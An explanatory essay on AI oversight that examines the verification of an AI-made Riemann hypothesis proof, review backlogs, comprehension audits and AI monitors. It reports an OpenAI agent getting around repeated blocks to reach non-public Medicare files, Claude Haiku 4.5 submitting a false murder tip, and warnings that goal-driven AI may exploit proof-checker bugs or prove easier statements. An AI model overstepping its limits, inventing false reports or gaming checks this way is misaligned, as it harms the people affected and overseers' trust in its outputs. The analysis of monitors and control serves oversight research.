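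Volunteers checked the proof without reading its 17 million lines. They compiled the whole archive, searched it for "sorry", the word that lets an author leave a gap in a Lean proof, and confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Then they ran the proof through several independently written kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, like any software, but that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

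These precautions would be excessive for checking a colleague's work, but an AI system whose only goal is to get a proof accepted might look for a bug to exploit. In the same Live Science article, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. Lean's reference manual recommends its strictest procedure for high-risk situations, including "unaligned AI". Someone first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment and leaves the proof blank. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated part of the computer, exports it, and replays it in the kernel. It also checks that the theorem proved is the one requested, so the producer can't pass by proving something easier.

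### What people still have to read

The kernel can't check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Suppose someone wrote the Riemann hypothesis in Lean but accidentally restricted it to numbers with a real part greater than 1. The statement "every zero in this region has real part 1/2" would then be true only because the zeta function has no zeros there. The kernel would correctly accept a short proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't establish the Riemann hypothesis.

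People therefore still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library, well before the proof existed. Alpöge's final theorem uses that statement. Maier reports that community members read the definitions by hand and found that they state the classical hypothesis, correctly excluding the trivial zeros and the one point where the function is undefined. They could ignore nearly everything else in the archive, because the kernel would have rejected the proof if any of the 819,000 intermediate results had contained a mistake.

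This was a favourable case for an overseer. The question was 167 years old, experts agreed on what it meant, and people with no stake in the answer had written the question down in advance. But an open-ended system may produce theorems about objects it has defined itself. To understand what such a theorem means, people would have to read the new definitions, then the definitions those rely on, until they reached ones they already knew.

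That can take a long time even when people write the definitions. Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a technical result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, recalls in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that fewer than ten lines of the paper reduced this result to a concrete statement about objects that undergraduates study. The community formalized the proof of that statement, which was about eight pages long, in six months. Formalizing those few lines took more than a year, partly because Mathlib did not yet contain the concept they used. Buzzard says he has always resisted trusting AI to formalize definitions.

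If an AI system writes the statement, the definitions and the proof, Lean's kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement under those definitions. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post points out that people may be able to live with a bug in a Python program, but a wrong definition in Lean can make everything built on it wrong.

### How understanding can follow

Alpöge wrote in his note on the Riemann proof that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. When Maier wrote about the proof three days after the announcement, nobody could explain it from end to end. Maynard also said no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has since called the Lean code "full of garbage"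 and suggested that much of it may turn out to be unnecessary.

Understanding the proof, as defined here, requires being able to say what would change if part of it were different. The kernel doesn't help much with this. It can confirm that the proof is valid, and it would reject a version missing an essential lemma. But it can't show which of the 819,000 results contain the new idea and which are there because the AI took a roundabout route, or whether the method would work for functions the proof doesn't cover.

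*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. It describes the proof as one hard estimate about prime numbers followed by two well-understood steps. The first uses the estimate to establish a region where the zeta function has no zeros, and the second uses a symmetry of the function to show that the remaining zeros lie on the critical line. For the guide, kernels also checked separately that the later steps follow if the estimate is true. A mathematician can therefore already explain the outline, even though most of the difficulty is in the estimate.

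Verification may make this work easier, because readers who know that every step is correct don't have to look for mistakes. In the Lean community's archive, one participant welcomes the full verification of a different result because, as a reader, they can now concentrate on its more interesting geometric parts.

AI-made proofs can turn out to be simple. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, including a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. To shorten a proof that much, a person has to know which of its ideas are essential. According to the article, mathematicians normally acquire this knowledge while looking for a proof, because they learn from months of failed attempts why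 other approaches don't work. Tao calls the knowledge surrounding a proof its "penumbra". People who receive a finished proof from an AI system have to acquire it afterwards.

Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the opposite case. Masullo wrote the 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that they were still working through it after computers had certified the 17 million lines. The draft is far shorter and Masullo can presumably explain it, but it's much harder to verify because people have to check it.

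Verification can therefore succeed with almost no learning if the criterion is exact, so a successful check isn't evidence of learning. The volunteers didn't need to predict what Alpöge's archive would contain, and studying a hundred earlier AI proofs wouldn't have made the kernel's check any more reliable.

Some mathematicians aren't very troubled by the lack of understanding. Buzzard points out in Live Science that a paper may have twenty authors who each understand only their own part. Computers have also helped with proofs for decades. In 1976 mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to thousands of cases and having a computer check each one. Confidence in the proof grew over the years even though nobody could check all the cases by hand.

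That attitude is reasonable if the only question is whether a theorem is true. Maynard objects that mathematicians wanted more than an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. An overseer usually wants more too. A proof that a flight-control program meets its specification can be valid even if the specification doesn't cover ice on the wings.

### Artifacts with no exact test

Most outputs an overseer has to judge are more like a drug, a policy or a new line of research than a theorem. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that AI has advanced fastest in areas such as code and mathematics, where checking is easy, formal and automatic. They call the difficulty of judging more open-ended work the verifier gap.

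The gap has two causes. The simpler one is that people know what test they want but can't get the result soon or cheaply. A biological hypothesis may need months of experiments, a drug may need years of clinical trials, and engineers have to stress a new material to learn how well it holds up. Cao and Yang worry mainly that slow feedback holds back an AI system's improvement. An overseer instead has to decide what to permit while the result is still unknown.

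Judging an artifact is harder when it introduces a new concept whose worth no current test can measure. Cao and Yang's examples include entropy, the gene and the algorithm. People couldn't have measured the value of these concepts by how well they served an existing purpose, because much of that value came from theories and technologies the concepts made possible.

Cao and Yang offer a formula that makes the problem clearer. A new concept has to repay the cost of defining it by shortening the solutions to a family of problems:

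length of the definition + total length of the solutions with the concept < total length of the solutions without it

They also require the concept to let people solve some problems that nobody could previously solve with the same effort. Suppose that a concept takes 50 lines to define and shortens each solution by 5 lines. It breaks even after ten problems. An overseer who knows of only four will calculate that the concept adds 30 lines overall and reject it. If another hundred problems turn up later, the concept will save 470 lines overall. The formula is exact, but the overseer can't apply it properly without knowing which problems people will want to solve.

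The Riemann proof has some of this difficulty despite its exact criterion. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the kernel's result didn't surprise them. Tao said in a March interview, which Understanding AI quotes, that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The kernel that certifies the theorem can't measure the value of the new mathematics, which will depend on what other people manage to do with it.

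Cao and Yang suggest that AI systems may need to keep apparently useless concepts until their value becomes clear, as human science does by letting many curious researchers follow different paths. This is sensible for ideas, since an unused definition in a library does little harm. It is less helpful for an overseer deciding whether to release a drug, who also worries about the opposite mistake of accepting a concept that looks valuable by today's tests but has harms those tests don't measure. Suppose a system designs an aircraft whose wings change shape in flight, and proposes a new measure of how close the aircraft is to losing lift. An authority could verify that the design scores well on this measure, but it would first have to decide whether the measure captures everything that matters about safety.

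People don't always need to understand how something works to make such decisions. Drug regulators can approve a medicine based on clinical trials when nobody knows exactly how it works. Conversely, an engineer might be able to explain why a new fuel burns so efficiently and still be unable to say whether the savings justify the risk of a spill near a reservoir. That depends on what the fuel will do, but also on how much risk people should have to bear and who would bear it.

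### Two research papers that failed

Research is a useful test of judging because experts have to decide whether a paper is good without an exact criterion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers by human researchers. One question was about the personas that language models can take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model changes in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to computers for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

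The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with code to reproduce the results. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviews describe failures that no test of the code would have caught. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on changing data, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. He called this "a huge leap". The conclusion would not follow even if every experiment had run as intended. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found its choice of experiments bizarre and its prose so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. Both reviewers had trouble telling what mattered in the papers, much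 as mathematicians did with the Navier–Stokes manuscript.

The authors also recognized much of what the agents did, and said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the questions. A reader who had predicted those hypotheses correctly would still have been wrong to expect good papers, because the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the best ideas too soon.

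The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that human experts later found. For example, both Africa and the AI reviewer noticed that the personality traits in the study looked hand-picked. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important, adding caveats when they should have redesigned the study. Deciding which faults are fatal to a paper takes judgment, whereas finding them one by one is close to verification.

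Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a gap between generating research and verifying it, because AI reviewers could reject papers that the agents couldn't improve. But they say they can't establish how accurate the reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A fair test of the reviewers' accuracy would also include good papers.

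The experiment is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own favoured approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may well do better, but what the experiment shows about reviewing may stay relevant to overseers for longer. Each reviewer had spent months on the same question before judging the agent's answer, and Kirgis and colleagues say that reviewing it in depth took days. An overseer who receives a truly novel artifact will rarely have an expert who has already worked out an answer to compare it with.

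Less prepared experts don't agree reliably. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, the conference to which the human researchers had submitted both papers, had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The reviewers knew their field and had learned from many earlier papers, which clearly helps, but it did not give them a common standard for which papers were good enough.

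### What the artifacts leave out

An overseer may also lack evidence about situations that never came up. Hughes and colleagues write that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". For example, amateurs could learn to beat superhuman Go programs.

An overseer who can predict and explain everything a system has shown so far may still know nothing about conditions that never came up. Suppose a system produces a series of flight-control programs and trains each one in simulated weather. An inspector studies five hundred of them, learns to predict how the next will handle a crosswind, and can explain why. If the simulator never produces ice on only one wing, neither the programs nor the inspector will have learned anything about it. The inspector may still become more confident with each program, because the predictions keep coming true.

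An exact criterion can close this gap if it covers every case. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about all the zeros of the zeta function, so a proof would rule out any exception. Engineers can sometimes prove similar claims about a program, but only for the conditions they have thought to describe. Where no such proof exists, the authority has to search for failures itself by creating situations that the system's training would not have produced, as the people who beat the Go programs did.

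## When the overseer learns too slowly

An overseer may be able to learn whatever a system produces and then judge it, but still finish too late. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but most biologists recognized their importance only around 1900, sixteen years after his death.

The timing premise requires the overseer to finish learning before the decision is due. It can fail even if everything the overseer needs to know is available in advance, because studying takes time and new artifacts keep arriving.

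### "Eventually" has no date

In 1967 the theorist E. Mark Gold proposed a definition of successful learning that has no deadline. A learner receives an endless stream of examples and makes a guess after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached that point, and often it can't.

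Suppose an aircraft can fail in a finite number of ways, and each will happen sooner or later. An inspector who always guesses that the kinds of failure seen so far are the only ones will one day be right and stay right. But after ten years without a new kind of failure, the inspector still can't tell whether the list is complete or a rare kind just hasn't happened yet.

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study how fast errors can fall for a learner that sees labelled examples from a fixed source and then labels new ones. They assume that a known class contains rules that fit the source perfectly or arbitrarily closely. They prove that, apart from a few trivial cases, the best possible rate is exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow, and that the class of rules determines which.

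The rate is exponential if the class is finite. Suppose engineers know that one of eight rules determines which parts will crack, and that each of the seven wrong rules mislabels at least 10% of parts. The chance that some wrong rule still fits after they test n parts is at most 7 × 0.9ⁿ. This bound is 3.6% after 50 parts and 0.02% after 100.

For rules with a cut-off, the rate is linear, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Suppose parts crack above some unknown temperature, and engineers test them at random temperatures spread evenly over a range. The cut-off lies between the hottest part that survived and the coolest that cracked, so they guess the midpoint. Their expected error is about 1% after 50 tests, and doubling the number of tests to 100 only halves it to 0.5%.

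The engineers' error can fall arbitrarily slowly if they can't rule anything out. Suppose the list of part designs is endless, and each is sound or unsound regardless of the others. The engineers are right about the designs they have tested and can only guess about the rest. Their error still falls towards zero, because the rarer designs turn up in time. But if enough of the designs are rare, it falls more slowly than any schedule set in advance. Bousquet and colleagues point out that a learner in this position can't predict how fast its errors will fall.

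Even when the error falls exponentially, engineers can't always calculate beforehand how many examples will be enough, because the speed also depends on the source, which the learner doesn't know. The theory of PAC learning lets them do this for the eight rules and the cut-off. But Bousquet and colleagues show that for some other classes, the error falls exponentially for every source, yet no single number of examples is enough for all sources.

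Rare cases also matter in a simpler model of practical experience. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) treats experience as the set of situations a learner already knows how to handle. If there are 100 equally common situations and the learner masters each one the first time it comes up, the chance that the next is unfamiliar is about 37% after 100 cases and 0.004% after 1,000. If the list of situations is instead endless, and the probability of the kth most common one is proportional to 1/k², the chance is about 7% after 100 cases but still 2% after 1,000. With the endless list, the learner does better early on but much worse later, because there are always rare situations it hasn't met.

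Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalization, so people who can reason from one case to another should do better than the model implies. But both theories assume that the source of examples stays the same. An open-ended system keeps changing what it produces, which presumably slows an overseer's learning further.

### A queue that never clears

The delay also depends on how fast the artifacts arrive. Suppose a system issues 50 artifacts a week and a team of overseers masters 30 a week, in order of arrival.

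| Time since the start | Issued | Mastered | Waiting | Wait for the newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 650 | 390 | 260 | 9 weeks |
| 1 year | 2,600 | 1,560 | 1,040 | 35 weeks |
| 3 years | 7,800 | 4,680 | 3,120 | 104 weeks |

The team eventually gets to every artifact, so the weak conclusion is true of all of them. But each new artifact waits two-thirds as long as the system has already been running, so the delay grows without limit. If the team had to rule on each artifact within six months, it would meet the deadline for artifacts from the first nine months and miss it for all later ones.

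No artifact in this example is too hard for people to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to threaten human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand. If they are right, the number of artifacts that arrive each week is a more urgent problem for an overseer than the dispute between Deutsch and McGinn over the limits of the human mind.

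Learnability gives some reason to hope that the team will speed up, since each artifact it studies makes later ones easier to predict. If the team's pace rose by 1% a week while the system's stayed at 50 a week, the backlog would peak at about 570 after a year and disappear before the end of the second year. If the system's pace also rose by 1% a week, the backlog would keep growing, but the delay would level off at about 51 weeks. The delay therefore depends on whether the team speeds up as fast as the system does. The definition of learnability doesn't include this comparison, and novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict.

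Studying the artifacts in a different order doesn't solve the problem. A team that always takes the newest first will master 30 of each week's 50 promptly and never reach the other 20. Starting with the most important ones would be more sensible, but the team would have to recognize them before studying them.

### Signs that human review is falling behind

Software is a good place to look for such a backlog because AI already produces so much of it and developers leave records of their reviews. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They measured human review in AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Developers there propose changes as pull requests, and colleagues can comment on individual lines before anyone merges the changes into the project.

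The study covers 2,135 projects from 224 organizations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, they found signs of AI use in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, to nearly three times its earlier level.

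Human comments didn't keep up with the volume of code. Bodkin and colleagues counted comments per thousand lines of code in pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed. They capped the count at 20 comments per reviewer on each request so that a few very talkative reviewers could not distort it. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for requests that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others.

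Nearly three times as much code, with 36% to 46% as many comments per line, means about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more. This calculation is rough because the figures describe somewhat different groups, but it suggests that reviewers were working about as hard as before and didn't keep up with the growth in code. The team in the queue falls behind in the same way, without slowing down.

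The share of pull requests that got any formal review barely changed over the same period, staying at about 80% for those without signs of AI use. A manager who tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have noticed very little. The main exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of such accounts' requests in early 2024, but the share later dropped below 30%. It dropped only to about 40% among projects active throughout.

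Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. AI may write longer code for the same job, with many routine lines that need no comment, and developers may now ask an AI agent questions they would once have asked a colleague. Reviewers can also read carefully and write nothing. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, which seems right. They also quote people inside the companies, including the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

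### How using AI can slow the overseer down

The queue assumes that the team's pace holds steady. It could fall if people who rely on AI learn less from their work.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two exercises, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use an AI assistant that could write both solutions in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise code written by AI.

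Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest for debugging, which is probably the skill an overseer needs most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, an old model by now. A newer model would probably save more time, but it isn't obvious that it would help people learn more.

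Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. Participants who left all the coding to the AI were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. This is encouraging for overseers, because a few extra minutes appear to make a large difference. But participants chose their own approach, and the AI group had only 26 people, so the differences may reflect existing differences between participants rather than the effect of their approach.

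The experiment measured what people learned in one sitting. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI also wears down skills people already have. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when the operator has to step in. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and describe users who approve so many requests from an AI agent that they stop reading them, and experienced developers who assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Much of the evidence about AI agents is early or self-reported, but it fits decades of research on other kinds of automation.

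A small drop in the team's pace makes the wait much longer. If the team mastered 25 artifacts a week instead of 30, the newest artifact after a year would wait 52 weeks instead of 35. Forgetting also limits the team. In Novikov's model, the share of situations a learner can handle levels off at w/(w + u), where w is the chance of mastering an unfamiliar situation when it comes up and u is the chance of losing a familiar one. If w is 0.6 and u is 0.2, the limit is 75%.

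These effects could reinforce each other. A team that has fallen behind has a strong reason to let AI summarize the backlog, and if it learns less from the summaries, it will fall further behind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. They also want developers to build in pauses that make people think before approving something. These measures take time, so a team that adopts them may at first review fewer artifacts.

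### Slowing the system to a human pace

The most direct remedy is to slow the system down. In the illustration, this would mean giving up at least 20 artifacts a week.

In practice the system would have to run somewhat slower than the team, because artifacts arrive unevenly and some take longer to study than others. In the standard queueing model with random arrivals and study times, the average time from arrival to mastery is 1/(30 − a) weeks, where a is the average number of arrivals a week and 30 is the average number the team could master in a week. That is one week if a is 29 and ten weeks if a is 29.9. If a is 30, the average delay grows without limit, even though the team is as fast as the system.

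Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to force such a slowdown at companies that use AI to do AI research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting comes at short notice and might last up to ninety minutes. Participants can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the design, the code and the process, at least one of them must be able to explain it. They don't have to explain a trained model's behavior beyond what the industry currently understands.

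If the group fails, the company has to pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the people responsible understand it. Repeated failures would suspend a whole unit's right to release anything. If the only person who understands an important system leaves, the others would have about two months to learn it before they had to stop building on it.

The auditors grade what people understood when they approved the work and give no credit for what they learned afterwards. The audit therefore directly tests the timing premise, but only for understanding. Bodkin and colleagues state that errors of scientific judgment don't count as failures, so a team could pass by explaining a bad idea very well.

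Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If people fail to understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two auditors could together complete about two audits a week, so 90 would take most of a year. They suggest that auditors should also follow warning signs, such as a drop in review comments, to find likely failures sooner.

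The pilot would be a small effort for a large company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, plus the work of training the auditors and giving them access. The main burden of a real gate would be the projects it paused and the work people put off because they would have to understand it first. No company had tried the idea when they wrote, and they recognize that competition would tempt companies to weaken it. They would like regulators to require it eventually.

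An overseer could instead limit how complicated the artifacts are. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, suggest a complexity budget that people could raise or lower depending on how much they could understand and evaluate. If simpler artifacts took the team in the illustration 40% less time to study, it could master 50 a week and the system would not have to slow down. But Sheth and colleagues don't say how to measure complexity. A limit on each artifact would also be easy to get around, because a system could split one complicated design into twenty simple ones. The team would then have just as much to learn, and would also need to work out how the pieces fit together.

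In the trilemma that Sheth and colleagues (2025) describe, an overseer who insists on safety has to give up either some novelty, as with a complexity budget, or speed, as with a gate. They say the choice should depend on the application. For drug discovery, they would accept slower exploration so that people have time to validate the results. In games and art, where the risks are generally lower, they would put speed and novelty ahead of safety. For autonomous vehicles, which need quick and reliable responses, they would give novelty a lower priority.

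Sheth and colleagues also set out the opposing view that heavy precautions would hold back a field whose systems can't yet do much harm. That view was easier to believe in 2025. Bodkin and colleagues point to high-profile incidents in 2026 involving models that AI companies had not released, and argue that risks from automated research can arise before any public release, so rules that apply only at release would not cover them.

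### Letting AI observers do the learning

If people don't want to slow the system down, they can let faster observers learn in their place, and some already do. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who says staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first produces.

Sheth and colleagues suggest arranging overseers in layers, with a cheap monitor that checks every artifact and passes the worrying ones up to more expensive overseers. Suppose an AI monitor clears 25 of the 50 artifacts each week and sends the other 25 to the team. The team can master 30 a week, so the backlog disappears. But no person studies the 25 that the monitor clears. If one artifact in 50 is harmful and the monitor wrongly clears a tenth of the harmful ones, about five harmful artifacts a year will go into use without a person examining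 them.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how well AI can judge new work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

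Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at general tasks for AI agents. So an overseer can't assume that a model good at doing work will also be good at choosing which work is worth doing.

The human figure is less impressive than it looks because the test consists of the clearer cases. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had kept only the preferences that researchers felt strongly about. It reached 77% when they also dropped pairs with close scores. Human judgment of the excluded cases may be little better than chance. Careful discussion helped, but it takes time that a team with a backlog doesn't have.

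Other limits of the test make it hard to say how far behind the models are. The answers counted as correct are researchers' opinions about proposals that nobody has carried out, so a model could disagree with them and be right. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objects that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. An AI observer with a week to study each proposal and run experiments might do much better, and could still be faster than a person.

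Sheth and colleagues suggest overseeing a system that keeps changing with an AI that is itself open-ended and evolves alongside it. Such an overseer might keep up with the system when people can't. But its judgments would also become more novel over time, so people would have a second system to keep up with. Methods such as debate might let people check the overseer's reasoning a piece at a time, though obfuscated arguments limit how well this works.

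Bodkin and colleagues reject AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone can show it is adequate. An authority could gather some evidence of this by spot-checking the monitor. In the illustration, the team has time to study about five extra artifacts a week, so it could check a random fifth of those the monitor has cleared. If the monitor cleared five harmful artifacts in a year, the team's checks would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all of them.

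## When the overseer learns only after deployment

An overseer may also discover what is wrong with an artifact only after people have started using it. Sometimes this happens because nobody examined the available evidence in time. An authority that approves aircraft before its inspectors have finished reading the drawings can fix this problem by waiting. In other cases the evidence is the artifact's own effects, which don't exist until someone deploys it. Suppose a new fuel slowly harms the soil around airports in a way no theory predicts. The authority could postpone its decision for ten years and still not learn of the harm if nobody burned the fuel in that time.

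### Two incidents that came to light months late

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent looked up public spending on medicine. On a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the agent got around repeated blocks and reached files that weren't public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent first got in on June 18. OpenAI noticed in August and emailed the responsible agency on September 10, using a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". The government hadn't noticed the breach on its own. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) adds that the portal held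 only aggregated data and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

On July 18 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in or buying anything, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

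These cases involve only a delay in noticing the problem, because it was clear without seeing the consequences that an AI system shouldn't invent a witness. Anyone who had read the record of the model's actions on July 18 could have seen the problem that day, and a rule against submitting forms might have prevented it. Faster monitoring is the obvious remedy, though it gives the overseer more records to read.

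The incidents also show that deployment can begin before anyone decides to deploy. The developers were only running tests, but both agents affected other people's websites, so they were already deployed. Overseers who start work on the official release date would have missed both incidents.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The harder case, in which only use can reveal the effects, is an old problem in technology policy. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

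Collingridge gives the example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they couldn't have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harm is easy to see, but cars are hard to change because so many other technologies have grown up around them, which Collingridge calls entrenchment. Hughes and colleagues cite his book to support their advice on entrenched artifacts.

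Collingridge thought that attempts to predict the effects of new technologies would fail, and that people should instead make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can soon undo. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system of many small units, which leaves more options open than a system of a few very large units that need specialized infrastructure. For a new aircraft, an authority could allow only ten at first and make sure that airlines keep enough older aircraft to replace them.

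Collingridge accepted that this kind of flexibility costs money. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't work out the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone. Croy replies that they still need some idea of how serious mistakes will be, because trivial ones wouldn't justify the expense. He concludes that partial prediction is often possible, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

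Overseers are rarely in complete ignorance, though Croy is right that they couldn't set a sensible budget if they were. For example, an authority that knows nothing about a fuel's effect on soil still knows that it can ground ten aircraft more easily than ten thousand.

The historical record also contradicts the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, and gives two reasons that bear on oversight. First, a new technology often does harm in familiar ways, for instance through exhaust gases whose chemistry scientists already understand. Second, engineers can build several layers of protection into a complicated system such as civil aviation, where people can't fully analyse the risks in advance. A few competent organizations run the system and carefully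 track minor failures, so they can often learn from them before a major one happens.

Such success has limits. Regulation often lags behind a new technology and catches up later, which works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The same article finds that people have managed risks less well when the cause of harm is newly identified, when the danger depends on how society responds, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear boundaries. An open-ended system could produce some artifacts with familiar risks and others with these harder ones. A wing with a new shape will probably fail in a way that engineers recognize. A new type of financial market would be risky mainly because of what traders did with it.

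### When late learning is good enough

Learning of mistakes only after deployment does little harm if no single mistake matters much. Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. A program that recommends songs is probably an example. If it annoys people for a week, its developers can retrain it on the complaints.

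Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before a system trained on the latest data can be in use. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most

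constant × ρ × k × √T

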